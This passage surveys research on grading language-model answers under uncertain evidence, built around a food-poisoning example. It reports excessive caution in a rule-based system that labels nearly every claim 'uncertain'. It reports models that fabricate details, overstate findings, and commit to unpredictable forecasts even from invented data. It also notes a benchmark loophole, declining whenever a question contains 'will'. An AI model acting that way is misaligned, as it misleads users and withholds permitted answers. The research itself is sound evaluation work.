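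An evaluator can apply Hempel's point about relevance by removing one clue at a time. Without the guest list, the inspector would have to reconsider the twelve dinner dishes. Without the laboratory report, she would have to reconsider the salmon and the potato salad, and without the survey she couldn't rank the two remaining dishes. All three documents therefore matter. Removing the caterer's name changes nothing, so a rubric has no reason to require it. Two experts with different interests could both accept this test.

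The test fails when evidence overlaps. If two laboratories had independently cleared the salmon, removing either report alone would change nothing, and the test would classify both as unnecessary. A tester would have to remove them together to see that at least one is needed. The padding check relies on models to identify the core of the answer. If they all overlooked the rice, the check could delete it from the rubric, and the benchmark would then fail to detect answers that omit it. A human reviewer might notice the deletion and restore the rice.

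Having several people write the rubric can also reduce the influence of one person's view. In a related task, two annotators independently chose which of seven types of reasoning each WildTrace question required, and agreed on 92 of 98. Writing a list of required points from scratch leaves much more room for disagreement. If two people write the rubric, keeping only the points they share omits the rice whenever either of them forgets it, while keeping every point includes their private interests. A reasonable compromise is to keep the shared points and apply the removal test to the disputed ones.

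The evidence is less useful for setting the weights. Each document could be weighted by how many bits of uncertainty it removes, but that number depends on the order of reading. If the guest list has already narrowed the possibilities to four dishes, the laboratory report cuts them to two, which removes 1 bit. If the report is read first, it cuts sixteen dishes to fourteen, which removes only 0.19 bits. An expert still has to judge how much each omission would harm the person asking.

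### Long answers and false balance

Adding text to a response can raise its recall but never lower it, so a response that named all sixteen dishes would include both live alternatives. HeurekaBench counters this by giving only partial credit for a fact that appears in a long list of plausible options. WildTrace removes padding from its rubrics, so irrelevant details neither raise nor lower the score.

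Grading with a rubric can also miss errors in the additional text. The judge normally sees only the question, the rubric and the response, so Chen and colleagues regraded 124 responses with the relevant passages included. The average score rose by 3.6 percentage points, so grading without the passages had not inflated scores overall. But 6% of the responses lost at least 20 points. Chen and colleagues link these drops to answers that looked plausible under the rubric but contradicted the passages or contained invented details.

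Rewarding a response for mentioning alternatives can lead to false balance, where a weak alternative gets as much room as a strong one. "The chicken salad and the rice are both possible" includes every live candidate but implies even odds, when the documents support odds of three to one. This response omits the survey evidence. A rubric can catch the omission by making the ranking a separate point, as the five-point list above does, or by deducting points when a response treats unequal candidates as equal.

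Giving each alternative equal space is more misleading when one is much weaker. If the survey had favoured the chicken salad by 99 to 1, a response with one paragraph on each dish would mislead the inspector about the evidence, even if every sentence were true. One clause about the rice would be enough, such as "the rice remains possible, though the survey makes it very unlikely".

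## How specific and how strong an answer the evidence allows

A response can name every dish that could still be the cause and yet claim more than the evidence supports. "The rice remains possible, but the laboratory proved that the chicken salad did it" includes the rice, but the laboratory didn't prove that the chicken salad was the cause. Answer A also claims too much, by picking one dish when the documents leave two possible.

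Response A is more specific than the evidence allows, meaning that it rules out too many possible answers. The false appeal to proof makes a claim too strong. A claim's strength depends on how certain it sounds, how widely it applies and whether it asserts a cause. Both faults are overclaiming. A response can also claim less than the evidence allows, as C does when it says only that the cause was on the buffet.

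### Accuracy against informativeness

Psychologists studied specificity in people long before anyone measured it in language models. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe a trade-off in which a coarse estimate is more likely to be accurate than a precise one but tells the listener less. The philosopher Isaac Levi had already treated the choice of a conclusion as a gamble in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), where an inquirer weighs the value of new information against the risk of error.

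An essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern gives an example with the same structure as answers A and B. Asked who will win the Republican nomination, a person might say "Trump" or "Trump or DeSantis". The shorter reply is more informative, but the longer one is more likely to be accurate. The essay uses this trade-off to question the common view that people who give too-narrow ranges in experiments are overconfident. They may instead have accepted a higher risk of error in order to say something useful.

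People seem to give overly precise answers knowingly. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precisely to answer, and found that those who knew little often gave answers too precise for their own confidence. When "don't know" was available, people could use it to avoid this conflict between precision and confidence.

A listener who hears only the answer "the chicken salad" can't tell whether it is a risky guess or a well-supported finding. Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue that a standard for estimates should consider the people who use them to make decisions, as well as how often the estimates are right.

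### Credit for a less specific answer

GRANOLA, an early scoring scheme for language models, gives some credit for answers at several levels of detail. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, point out that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" both correctly answer the question of when Barack Obama was born. They list the correct answers from finest to coarsest and report two scores. Accuracy counts a match at any level, while informativeness falls with each step down the list:

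informativeness = exp(−λ × (level − 1))

A correct answer at level 1, the most specific level, scores 1, and a wrong answer scores 0. The tester chooses λ, which sets how quickly the score falls as correct answers become less specific. *InFact*, a training method by Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), instead gives a correct answer 1 ÷ √level, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.

Both formulas count levels without asking how much each one rules out. If somebody inserted "a cold dish" between "a buffet dish" and "the chicken salad", the score for "a buffet dish" would fall although its meaning had not changed. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, avoid this by measuring the uncertainty that an answer removes:

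credit = log(prior ÷ remaining) ÷ log(prior ÷ finest)

Here "prior" is the number of possibilities at the start, "remaining" is the number the answer leaves open, and "finest" is the number left by the most specific answer the test allows. The formula divides the bits of uncertainty the answer removes by the bits the most specific answer would remove. A correct answer scores this fraction, a wrong answer scores −1 and a response with no answer scores 0. For a date within a 1,000-year span, the exact day scores 1, the right year about 0.54 and the right century about 0.18.

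For the inspector's question, the prior covers sixteen dishes and the most specific answer names one. A scores log₂ 16 ÷ log₂ 16 = 1 if the chicken salad was to blame and −1 if the rice was, so its expected score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. B leaves two dishes and scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. C leaves four and scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Neither B nor C can be wrong if the documents are accurate. The table compares the three schemes, treating one dish as level 1, two dishes as level 2 and the buffet as level 3.

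| Answer | GRANOLA informativeness, λ = 0.5 | InFact | Ellinger and Groh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the chicken salad | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B: the chicken salad or the rice | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| C: something on the buffet | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| E: no conclusion is possible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRANOLA's informativeness score ranks A first unless λ is below about 0.29, though B would rank higher on its separate accuracy score. The other two schemes rank B first. D scores the same as A under all three because D's background facts don't change which dish it names.

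B's score of 0.75 requires extending Ellinger and Groh's method. Their levels fit inside one another, as a city lies within a country, and they acknowledge that they can't evaluate alternatives such as "either A or B". Applied literally, their formula would apparently give B a score of −1. Even with the extension, B's second half, "The chicken salad is likelier", adds nothing to the score because it rules out no dish.

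### The price of an error

The order of the answers also depends on the penalty for being wrong, which Ellinger and Groh fix at 1. The expected scores with other penalties are:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

With no penalty, A scores the same as B. A scores lower than C when the penalty is above 1, and lower than giving no answer when it is above 3. The figures for A match those under the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed, but this measure also gives B and C credit for what they exclude.

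Stronger evidence for the chicken salad would eventually make A the better answer. A overtakes B when the odds in favour of the chicken salad exceed

3 + 4 × penalty

to 1. With a penalty of 1, which might suit the decision about the leftovers, the odds must exceed 7 to 1, and with a penalty of 9, which might suit a prosecution, they must exceed 39 to 1. At odds of 99 to 1, the inspector could drop the rice unless an error cost more than 24 times as much as a complete answer was worth.

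However, the formula raises the threshold when easily excluded possibilities are added. If the caterer had served 64 dishes instead of 16, B would earn 5 ÷ 6 and the threshold at a penalty of 1 would rise from 7 to 11. The inspector can immediately rule out the 48 extra dinner dishes using the guest list, so they should not affect whether the inspector mentions the rice. A tester can avoid this problem by setting the required odds directly and using the score only to compare responses. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge the wider problem that a fixed penalty and an assumption of equal likelihood ignore how useful information is in a particular setting.

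### Teaching a model how much detail to give

A model's answer is often partly right and partly fabricated. When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times for an economist's date of birth, it gave three different dates, all in 1958, the correct year. Their method, DRAG, samples several responses and uses a model to state the most specific answer they share. In their tests, it raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average when coarser answers counted as correct.

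Ellinger and Groh trained models to give such an answer directly. They asked each model 20 times when and where each person in a set of famous people was born and died, and looked for the most specific answer that at least 16 of the 20 responses shared. If the responses agreed on the year but not the day, they trained the model to give the year. If enough responses were usable but agreed on nothing, they trained it to say "I don't know". A second set of questions covered other subjects, such as authors and their books.

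A crude alternative, used for comparison, cuts every answer down to the same level, such as the year or the country. That level is the one that scored highest on the test itself, which makes the alternative harder to beat. Scores run from −1 to 1.

| Model | Dates: untrained | Dates: trained | Dates: one level | Places: untrained | Places: trained | Places: one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
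| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.34 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 | −0.19 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Training helped the three smaller models on both dates and places. For Gemma, the largest, deleting the day and month from every answer would have worked better on dates than training did. On types of questions not included in training, all four models gave less specific answers more often when they had initially been less confident. But Gemma also began to answer questions it had previously declined, often wrongly, and these errors lowered its score more than the extra correct answers raised it.

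In the wedding example, this training could miss the answer the evidence warrants. Suppose 15 of a model's 20 responses name the chicken salad and five name the rice, matching the odds. Fifteen is below the threshold of 16, and the procedure has no level for "one of these two dishes", so the model would learn to give the next level up, which is the buffet (answer C).

It also measures agreement among responses, which shows what a model tends to produce, while the inspector needs to know what the survey supports. Ellinger and Groh note that a model can repeat a false association consistently. A model that always blames chicken would name the chicken salad 20 times out of 20, whatever the survey contained. For questions with supplied evidence, the training target would have to come from the documents.

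In InFact, Cohen and colleagues instead train a model on a more detailed correct answer when its own is correct but coarse, and train it to abstain when it is wrong. Ordinary training on the most detailed answers raised a model with 8 billion parameters from 61.1% to 71.5% on GRANOLA's accuracy score and from 53.4 to 58.0 on informativeness. Further training with the reward described above raised those scores to 74.8% and 64.2. Training a model on details it lacks may encourage it to invent others, which is why Ellinger and Groh used only information that each model had shown some sign of having.

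Another approach lets the user choose the balance between detail and accuracy. In *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a biography and specifies what share of its statements must be correct. The training examples were a model's own biographies, with the lowest-confidence statements removed until the rest met the target. Training raised the share of biographies that met a 90% target from 5.5% to 12.6%, and the share that met a 100% target from zero to 23.6%. Stating the target in the request without training didn't help.

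Most biographies still missed the target. Deleting statements also works poorly for an answer like A, which makes only one. Removing it would leave the inspector with nothing, while replacing "the chicken salad" with "the chicken salad or the rice" would keep most of the information.

### Judging detail without a fixed scale

Dates and places have ready-made levels of detail, but explanations don't. Ellinger and Groh asked two people to compare 200 pairs of answers to more varied questions and decide which answer in each pair was more finely detailed. The two people agreed on 68% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.55 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They then settled their disagreements, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna matched their final labels on 73.5% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.62.

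In the final labels, 21 of the 200 pairs were impossible to compare. "The kitchen let the food get warm" and "the chicken salad was contaminated" would probably also be impossible to compare, since the first describes how the illness arose and the second describes where. If the inspector asks why the guests fell ill, a grader can still check whether the documents support the level of detail in a response, but ranking two responses by detail will often be a matter of opinion.

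### The parts of a claim

Strength raises a different problem, because two responses can name the same dish and differ in how much they assert about it. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, offers a way to separate the elements. A scientific claim in this framework consists of a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary (the setting or population where the claim is supposed to hold) and a modal status, such as a possibility or an established fact. Applied to the wedding, the parts look like this:

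| Part | A claim the documents support | An overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The chicken salad made guests ill | The same |
| Strength | Better supported than the rice | Demonstrated |
| Boundary | The sick guests at this wedding | Anyone who eats from a buffet |
| Modal status | A probable cause | An established fact |

Strength and modal status are hard to distinguish, and Li's examples of strength include "possible". Boundary is the more useful addition because a cautiously worded claim can still cover too many cases.

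Li would have every output identify the claim that the evidence supports and a stronger claim that it doesn't support. For example, an AI system that proposes a new use for a drug might report that laboratory tests support the proposal under the conditions tested, but don't make the drug a clinically proven treatment for that use. The inspector would write, "The survey favours the chicken salad over the rice, but it doesn't show that the rice was safe."

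The framework also allows for more than one strongest claim. The evidence supports both "the cause was certainly one of two dishes" and "the cause was probably the chicken salad," and neither implies the other, so Answer B combines them. Li presents the scheme as conceptual and reports no test of whether graders can apply it consistently.

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, a 2025 work on how programs read science, describes a four-step scale for causal wording: no stated relationship, correlation, cause under certain conditions, and outright cause. For instance, "Sick guests had eaten the chicken salad more often" is a correlation, and "the chicken salad made them ill" is an outright cause. A program can place a finding and a news report about it on this scale and flag the report if it makes a stronger causal claim than the finding.

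*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) goes further and defines a suitably cautious response as one that states that the evidence can't establish a cause, names the specific obstacle and suggests how to overcome it. Here the obstacle might be that guests who took chicken salad usually took rice as well, and a laboratory test of both leftovers could show which was contaminated. This is a better standard than counting cautious words, because a model can't meet it by adding "may" to every sentence.

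### Summaries that go beyond their sources

Scope often widens when a model summarises research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals. The texts were 200 abstracts from scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes:

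- a finding about particular people becomes a general statement ("parental warmth is protective");
- a result in the past tense moves into the present;
- a description becomes a recommendation.

One study reported that the drug dulaglutide, taken once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary of the study called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and omitted the doses and the 26 weeks.

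Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one such broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries contained one, for the four newer models that received all three versions of the request.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
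| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for medical readers. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles.

These figures measure departures from the source's wording, which are not always overclaims. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence justified the broader statements, and they accept that some generalisations are warranted. Many careful writers make small changes like "did not increase" to "does not increase". The expert summaries make the result more convincing because they show that a short text for busy readers doesn't have to generalise more than its source.

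How often current models broaden a finding is an open question. All ten models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old. The newer ones mostly generalised more than the older ones, but we can't predict from this how the models of late 2026 behave. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a related study that did not repeat the experiment, found that models rated general scientific statements more highly than laypeople or experts did, which might explain why models write so many.

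A faithful summary can also repeat an overclaim from its source. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) points out that paywalls may leave a model with only an article's abstract, which may sound more certain than the discussion in the full text. The model would then report the finding correctly but overstate the strength of the evidence for it.

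### Measuring overstatement within a paper

To catch an inherited overclaim, a grader has to compare the abstract with the results. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models found the relevant evidence in each paper and scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). They scored it first from the paper alone, then again with each peer reviewer's comments. Adding the comments raised the scores by 0.028 on average.

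James and colleagues then reworded a claim from one paper while keeping the evidence the same. The version beginning "observations suggest" scored 0.1, the one describing a "consistent" effect scored 0.6, and the one in which the researchers "formally prove" the result scored 0.85. The scores rise in the right order, but the last version changes more than the tone, because it adds a formal proof that nobody carried out.

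Two people with doctoral-level knowledge of the field rated 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. This result is encouraging, but 30 claims is a very small sample. When James and colleagues tested other models, they measured agreement with the averaged scores of the original eight models, so a mistake common to those eight would count as correct.

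The scale also measures only overstatement, but a test of strength needs to detect understatement too. Answer E would probably score close to 0, since it says the evidence settles nothing and so can hardly overstate it.

### When caution goes too far

A pilot study found that explicit rules for caution can produce that fault. For *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) collected 16 packages of research papers on AI and wrote 96 conclusions that a reader might draw from them. People labelled 61 as moderately supported and 35 as weakly supported. Under the labelling guidelines, a narrow scope alone was no reason to lower the label. A conclusion counted as moderately supported if it claimed only what the experiments had measured and the experiments supported it directly.

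The CalBrief system used a model to list each paper's role and the gaps in the evidence, then applied fixed rules to choose a label for each takeaway. One rule returned "uncertain" whenever a relevant gap remained, such as the lack of outside validation. Research papers nearly always have such a gap, and the system matched the human label for only 3% of takeaways. Labelling every takeaway "moderate" would have matched 64%, and three models that Fu and colleagues asked directly matched 64% to 69%.

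The same rules would make answer B worse. Nobody tested the wedding's chicken salad for every possible germ, so a rule that treats any gap in the evidence as decisive would change the answer from "the chicken salad or the rice" to "uncertain".

Part of the failure comes from the scoring, though. CalBrief could also answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence", and since people had used only "moderate" and "weak", either of the extra labels always counted as wrong. Fu and colleagues separated the causes with three other models, using a score that averages performance over the two human labels:

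| Condition | Score | Share of the total drop |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels available | 0.530 | |
| Four labels available | 0.223 | 63% |
| Four labels, with the listed gaps and limits of scope | 0.219 | 1% |
| The full CalBrief system | 0.041 | 36% |

The extra labels account for most of the drop. When Fu and colleagues converted "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" to "weak" after the fact, Claude Sonnet's best score rose to 0.647, above the 0.555 it had achieved with two labels. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash showed no such gain. A model may therefore have judged the evidence sensibly but scored badly because the grader had no matching label for its answer. The rules' share of the total drop, 36%, is a better measure of misplaced caution, though it comes from a small set of papers in one field.

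### Comparison with systematic reviews

Medicine has more experience grading evidence. A systematic review gathers and appraises the studies on a medical question, and a widely used framework called GRADE helps reviewers rate how certain the resulting evidence is. Cochrane, a leading publisher of these reviews, links its wording to the ratings. According to *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness*, Cochrane suggests writing that a treatment "causes a large reduction" when the effect is large and certainty is high, and that "it is unclear if" the treatment has an effect when certainty is very low. A tester could use a table of such phrasings to check whether a model's wording fits the rating.

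Studies comparing models with expert ratings have reached very different results. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 freely available models to grade the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale, and they did no better than chance. A simple program that read the models' internal activity did better, though it relied mostly on the wording of the claims.

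The models in that study saw each claim without the research behind it, so the test shows little about how well a model judges evidence it has read. The grades are also weaker than they sound, because about 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, which Tayebi Arasteh sorted into bands by an automatic estimate of their risk of bias. An expert panel graded only a small minority of the claims.

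Models did much better when they had research publications to read. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which concerns microbes and cancer, most of the models' ratings were the same as the experts' consensus or one level away. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to be slightly more lenient than the experts and GPT-5 slightly stricter. An error of one level can still matter, since it could change "probably" to "possibly".

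Neither study tests the wording of a free-form answer. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) comes closer by letting models answer "insufficient data" or "uncertain effect", but they still choose from a fixed list. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) do use free-form answers in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* They turned more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews into questions, had AI agents search the web with those reviews blocked, and compared the agents' conclusions with Cochrane's fact by fact. The best agent scored 0.337 out of 1 on a combined measure of correctness and coverage.

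Cochrane's conclusions often state how certain the evidence is, so a model that expresses the wrong level of certainty could lose points on that score. It could also lose points for omitting a side effect or for a failed search, and we can't tell from the total which error lowered it. A direct test would be to give a model the same studies the reviewers had and compare the certainty expressed in its wording with their rating.

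### Hedging words and coarser answers

A writer who is unsure can hedge, as in "probably the chicken salad", or give a less specific answer, as in "the chicken salad or the rice". Hedging works only if the hedging words have a consistent meaning. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether they do for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. A model had to use a word like "perhaps" consistently, but not necessarily as people do. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled further responses and counted how many contradicted it. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences that contained a given phrase.

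The averages for different phrases were close, and the confidence behind a phrase varied between sets of questions. Most models kept the phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between the orderings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. A reader can therefore learn much less from the choice between "likely" and "perhaps" than from whether the model hedged at all.

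Ellinger and Groh also object that "Probably March 10, 1879" doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt, while "1879" does. The same is true of the wedding, and the difference can be measured in bits. The table assumes a reader who knows only that there were sixteen dishes and treats any that the answer doesn't distinguish as equally likely.

| Wording | Bits of uncertainty left |
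|---|---|
| "Something on the buffet" | 2 |
| "Probably the chicken salad", read as 75% | 1.79 |
| "The chicken salad or the rice" | 1 |
| "The chicken salad or the rice, at three to one" | 0.81 |

The hedged answer leaves more uncertainty than the two-dish answer because it leaves the remaining 25% unassigned, so the reader has to spread it over fifteen dishes, fourteen of which the documents exclude. The result also depends on how the reader understands "probably". If she takes it to mean 60%, 2.53 bits of uncertainty remain, and she would have learned more from answer C.

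The drawback of a coarser answer is that it omits which possibility is most likely. An inspector with time to test only one dish needs to know that the survey points to the chicken salad, and she can't learn that from "the chicken salad or the rice". Ellinger and Groh suggest combining the two methods, and answer B does this by naming both dishes and ranking them.

The papers on the failed tutoring programme give no odds, so "probably" may be the most exact word the answer can use. The answer can still say what remains uncertain: "Poor attendance was probably the main cause, but the papers don't show how much the tutors' lack of training mattered."

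## Committing or abstaining when the evidence is insufficient

A model can also deal with uncertainty by not answering, as Answer E ("No conclusion is possible") does. This would be the right response to some questions, depending on why the evidence falls short.

### Missing facts, open questions and narrowed ones

If the inspector gives the model only the caterer's menu, the model can't tell which dish made the guests ill. Other people have the relevant facts, so the model should ask for a guest list or a laboratory report. If she instead asks whether the caterer's next wedding will also make guests ill, no document can settle that yet, because the wedding hasn't happened.

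Her actual question, with all three documents, differs from both. The documents rule out fourteen dishes and favour one of the remaining two, so the model has plenty to report. Answer E treats her question like the one about the next wedding. A laboratory test of the chicken salad and the rice might still answer the question, so the best response would give answer B and suggest the test.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) separates questions that leave out a necessary fact from questions whose answers are unknown. For example, a dog owner might ask how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. A question with an unknown answer would stay unanswerable even with more details. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and also covers false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion and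 unclear requests. It has no category for questions where the evidence narrows the possible answers but doesn't settle which one is right.

Its definition of abstention is also very broad. A response counts as abstaining if it avoids a direct answer, including by adding caveats or answering only part of the question. A small language model judges whether each response abstains, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. B and E would probably both count as abstentions, so the score wouldn't show which one had used the documents.

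AbstentionBench is more useful for testing how models handle missing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues deleted the background from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question, and models often invented the deleted details. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average across the benchmark, than the models they were built from. Their written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can recognize internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. The models tested in AbstentionBench, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, are now old.

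### Deciding whether the documents are sufficient

A tester who supplies documents needs a way to decide whether they contain enough to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call documents sufficient if they contain all the information needed for a definitive answer, and insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. A grader can judge this without knowing the right answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same label as human graders on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

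The definition includes a non-numerical threshold. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country he lives in, because Texas also has a Paris. If the text also mentions that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, Joren and colleagues consider it sufficient, because it is then "almost certain" that he lives in France.

The label is either yes or no, so the inspector's three inconclusive documents would get the same label as the menu. Joren and colleagues suggest a graded score as future work, which could at least distinguish the documents from the menu. They want a model to abstain or ask for more information when its documents are insufficient and its own knowledge doesn't fill the gap. For the inspector's question, that advice favours E over B.

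Their results also show why a correct answer is poor evidence that the documents were sufficient. The leading models of 2024 answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the documents were insufficient. Some of these questions had only two possible answers, and for others the models filled the gap with knowledge from training.

Giving models documents also made them abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that drop is appropriate, because some of the documents contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient.

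### Checking that a question is still open

Researchers often write that something "remains unclear", and a later study may clear it up. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, collected 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions and had to check that they were still unsolved. When a model judged this only from the source's description of the problem, it labelled no question as answered or unknown. Jeong then required the model to cite follow-up evidence or choose "unknown". This changed the status of 56.5% of the questions in a sample of 200, and 14% became unknown.

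A similar check of the 657 hardest questions found none that had been resolved. Jeong acknowledges that the check can't detect an answer that appeared only in a narrative review or a guideline, and that nobody has measured how many resolved questions it misses. A question that is open today may also be settled by results from a trial published next month.

Open questions have no answer key, so OpenBioRQ grades responses against a checklist written in advance. One question asks whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system can prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. A response must mention a particular protein as a target, must acknowledge that no such treatment has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and must avoid claiming that one works. Other items require real supporting evidence. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3, and a judge marks it as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met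 (0):

score = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of weights

A response passes at 0.5. This suits the inspector's question better than a yes-or-no label, because a response must report what the evidence shows as well as what it leaves open. Here is how a checklist for her question might work:

| Requirement | Weight | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention both remaining dishes | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cite the guest list and the laboratory report | 2 | 0 | 0 |
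| Acknowledge that the documents do not settle the matter | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid presenting one dish as certain | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.8 | 0.5 |

B would score higher, but E would narrowly pass. Jeong expects evasive answers to fail because they miss the required facts and evidence, but with these weights, those omissions don't lower E's score quite enough for it to fail.

On the 657 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 66.7% with search tools and 60.8% without them. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model consulted the literature. A language model also writes the checklists, and experts haven't yet validated the grading.

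### Predictions that nobody can make

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) tested whether models abstain when an outcome is unpredictable. The main questions were whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin toss. Each of twelve models could give a probability, search the web, or tell the client that nobody can reliably predict the outcome. Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment.

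| What the model saw, in 40 cases | Rate of commitment |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and one earlier price | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

Even with the extra information from the full panel, the committed answers had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 for always answering "50%".

A second experiment, on 24 other events, tested whether the panel's content mattered. Aggarwal replaced the figures with the same asset's figures from another date and kept them consistent with one another, so that a model couldn't detect the change.

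| What the model saw, in 24 events | Rate of commitment |
|---|---|
| No full panel | 24.5% |
| A real panel | 37.6% |
| A panel with six invented indicators | 38.3% |
| A panel with every figure invented | 36.8% |

Invented figures raised commitment about as much as real ones, so the models were responding to the panel's presence rather than its accuracy. According to the methods, the 24.5% baseline included a short display with the price, its recent change and two indicators, although Aggarwal describes it as having no panel. The experiment therefore compares a short display with a long one.

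Three Claude models account for nearly all of the increase. Claude Sonnet 5 committed in 4.2% of cases with the short display, 62.5% with the real panel and 70.8% with the six invented indicators. Of the other nine models, four never committed, three nearly always did and two rarely did. One of the four, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly produced output that the scoring program couldn't read, which counted as not committing. Some models behaved very differently on another set of questions.

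Most of the commitments were weak. If Aggarwal had counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, the rate with the full panel in the first experiment would have been 7.5% instead of 54.0%. "About even odds" is arguably a warranted answer to such a question, but Aggarwal counts it as a failure. The result is therefore better evidence that models attempt predictions they should decline than that they make confident predictions.

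The models could usually recognise an unpredictable question when asked to. An instruction to classify the question before acting cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of the same length that asked only for thoroughness cut it to 47.6%.

### Controls with answerable questions

A model that declined everything would look perfect on a test made up entirely of unpredictable questions. Aggarwal therefore added answerable questions to three further sets, on cryptocurrency, sport and weather. These asked about the panel itself, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The twelve models declined none of the 864 answerable questions and made one error in the 859 they answered, so they could read the panels. Aggarwal then scored each model as follows:

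discrimination = share of unpredictable questions declined − share of answerable questions declined

A model that declines everything scores 0 percentage points (100 − 100), as does a model that declines nothing. Grok 4.3 scored 88, while two OpenAI models that committed every time scored 0.

Another measure failed this kind of check. Before training a small model to abstain, Aggarwal chose to score it by subtracting the percentage of wrong actions from the percentage of right ones, and set a target of +42. The test had 216 unpredictable questions and 72 answerable ones. A model that always declined would be right on 75% of them and wrong on 25%, so it would score +50 and beat the target without distinguishing between the two kinds of question. With equal numbers of each kind, it would have scored 0. Aggarwal had based the target on a different mix of questions, and dropped the measure after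 finding the problem.

The question sets also had a loophole. Every unpredictable question contained the word "will" and no answerable one did, so a model could score 100 by declining whenever it saw that word. This could have explained why a small model trained on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers, no longer committed in any of the original 40 cases. To rule that out, Aggarwal gave the model answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm would ring before the hour, and unanswerable ones about the present, such as whether a die already rolled and covered showed a six. It declined all of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones. The training was fragile, though. When the required format left no room for written reasoning, accuracy on answerable questions fell from at least 88.9% to between 46.3% and 77.8%.

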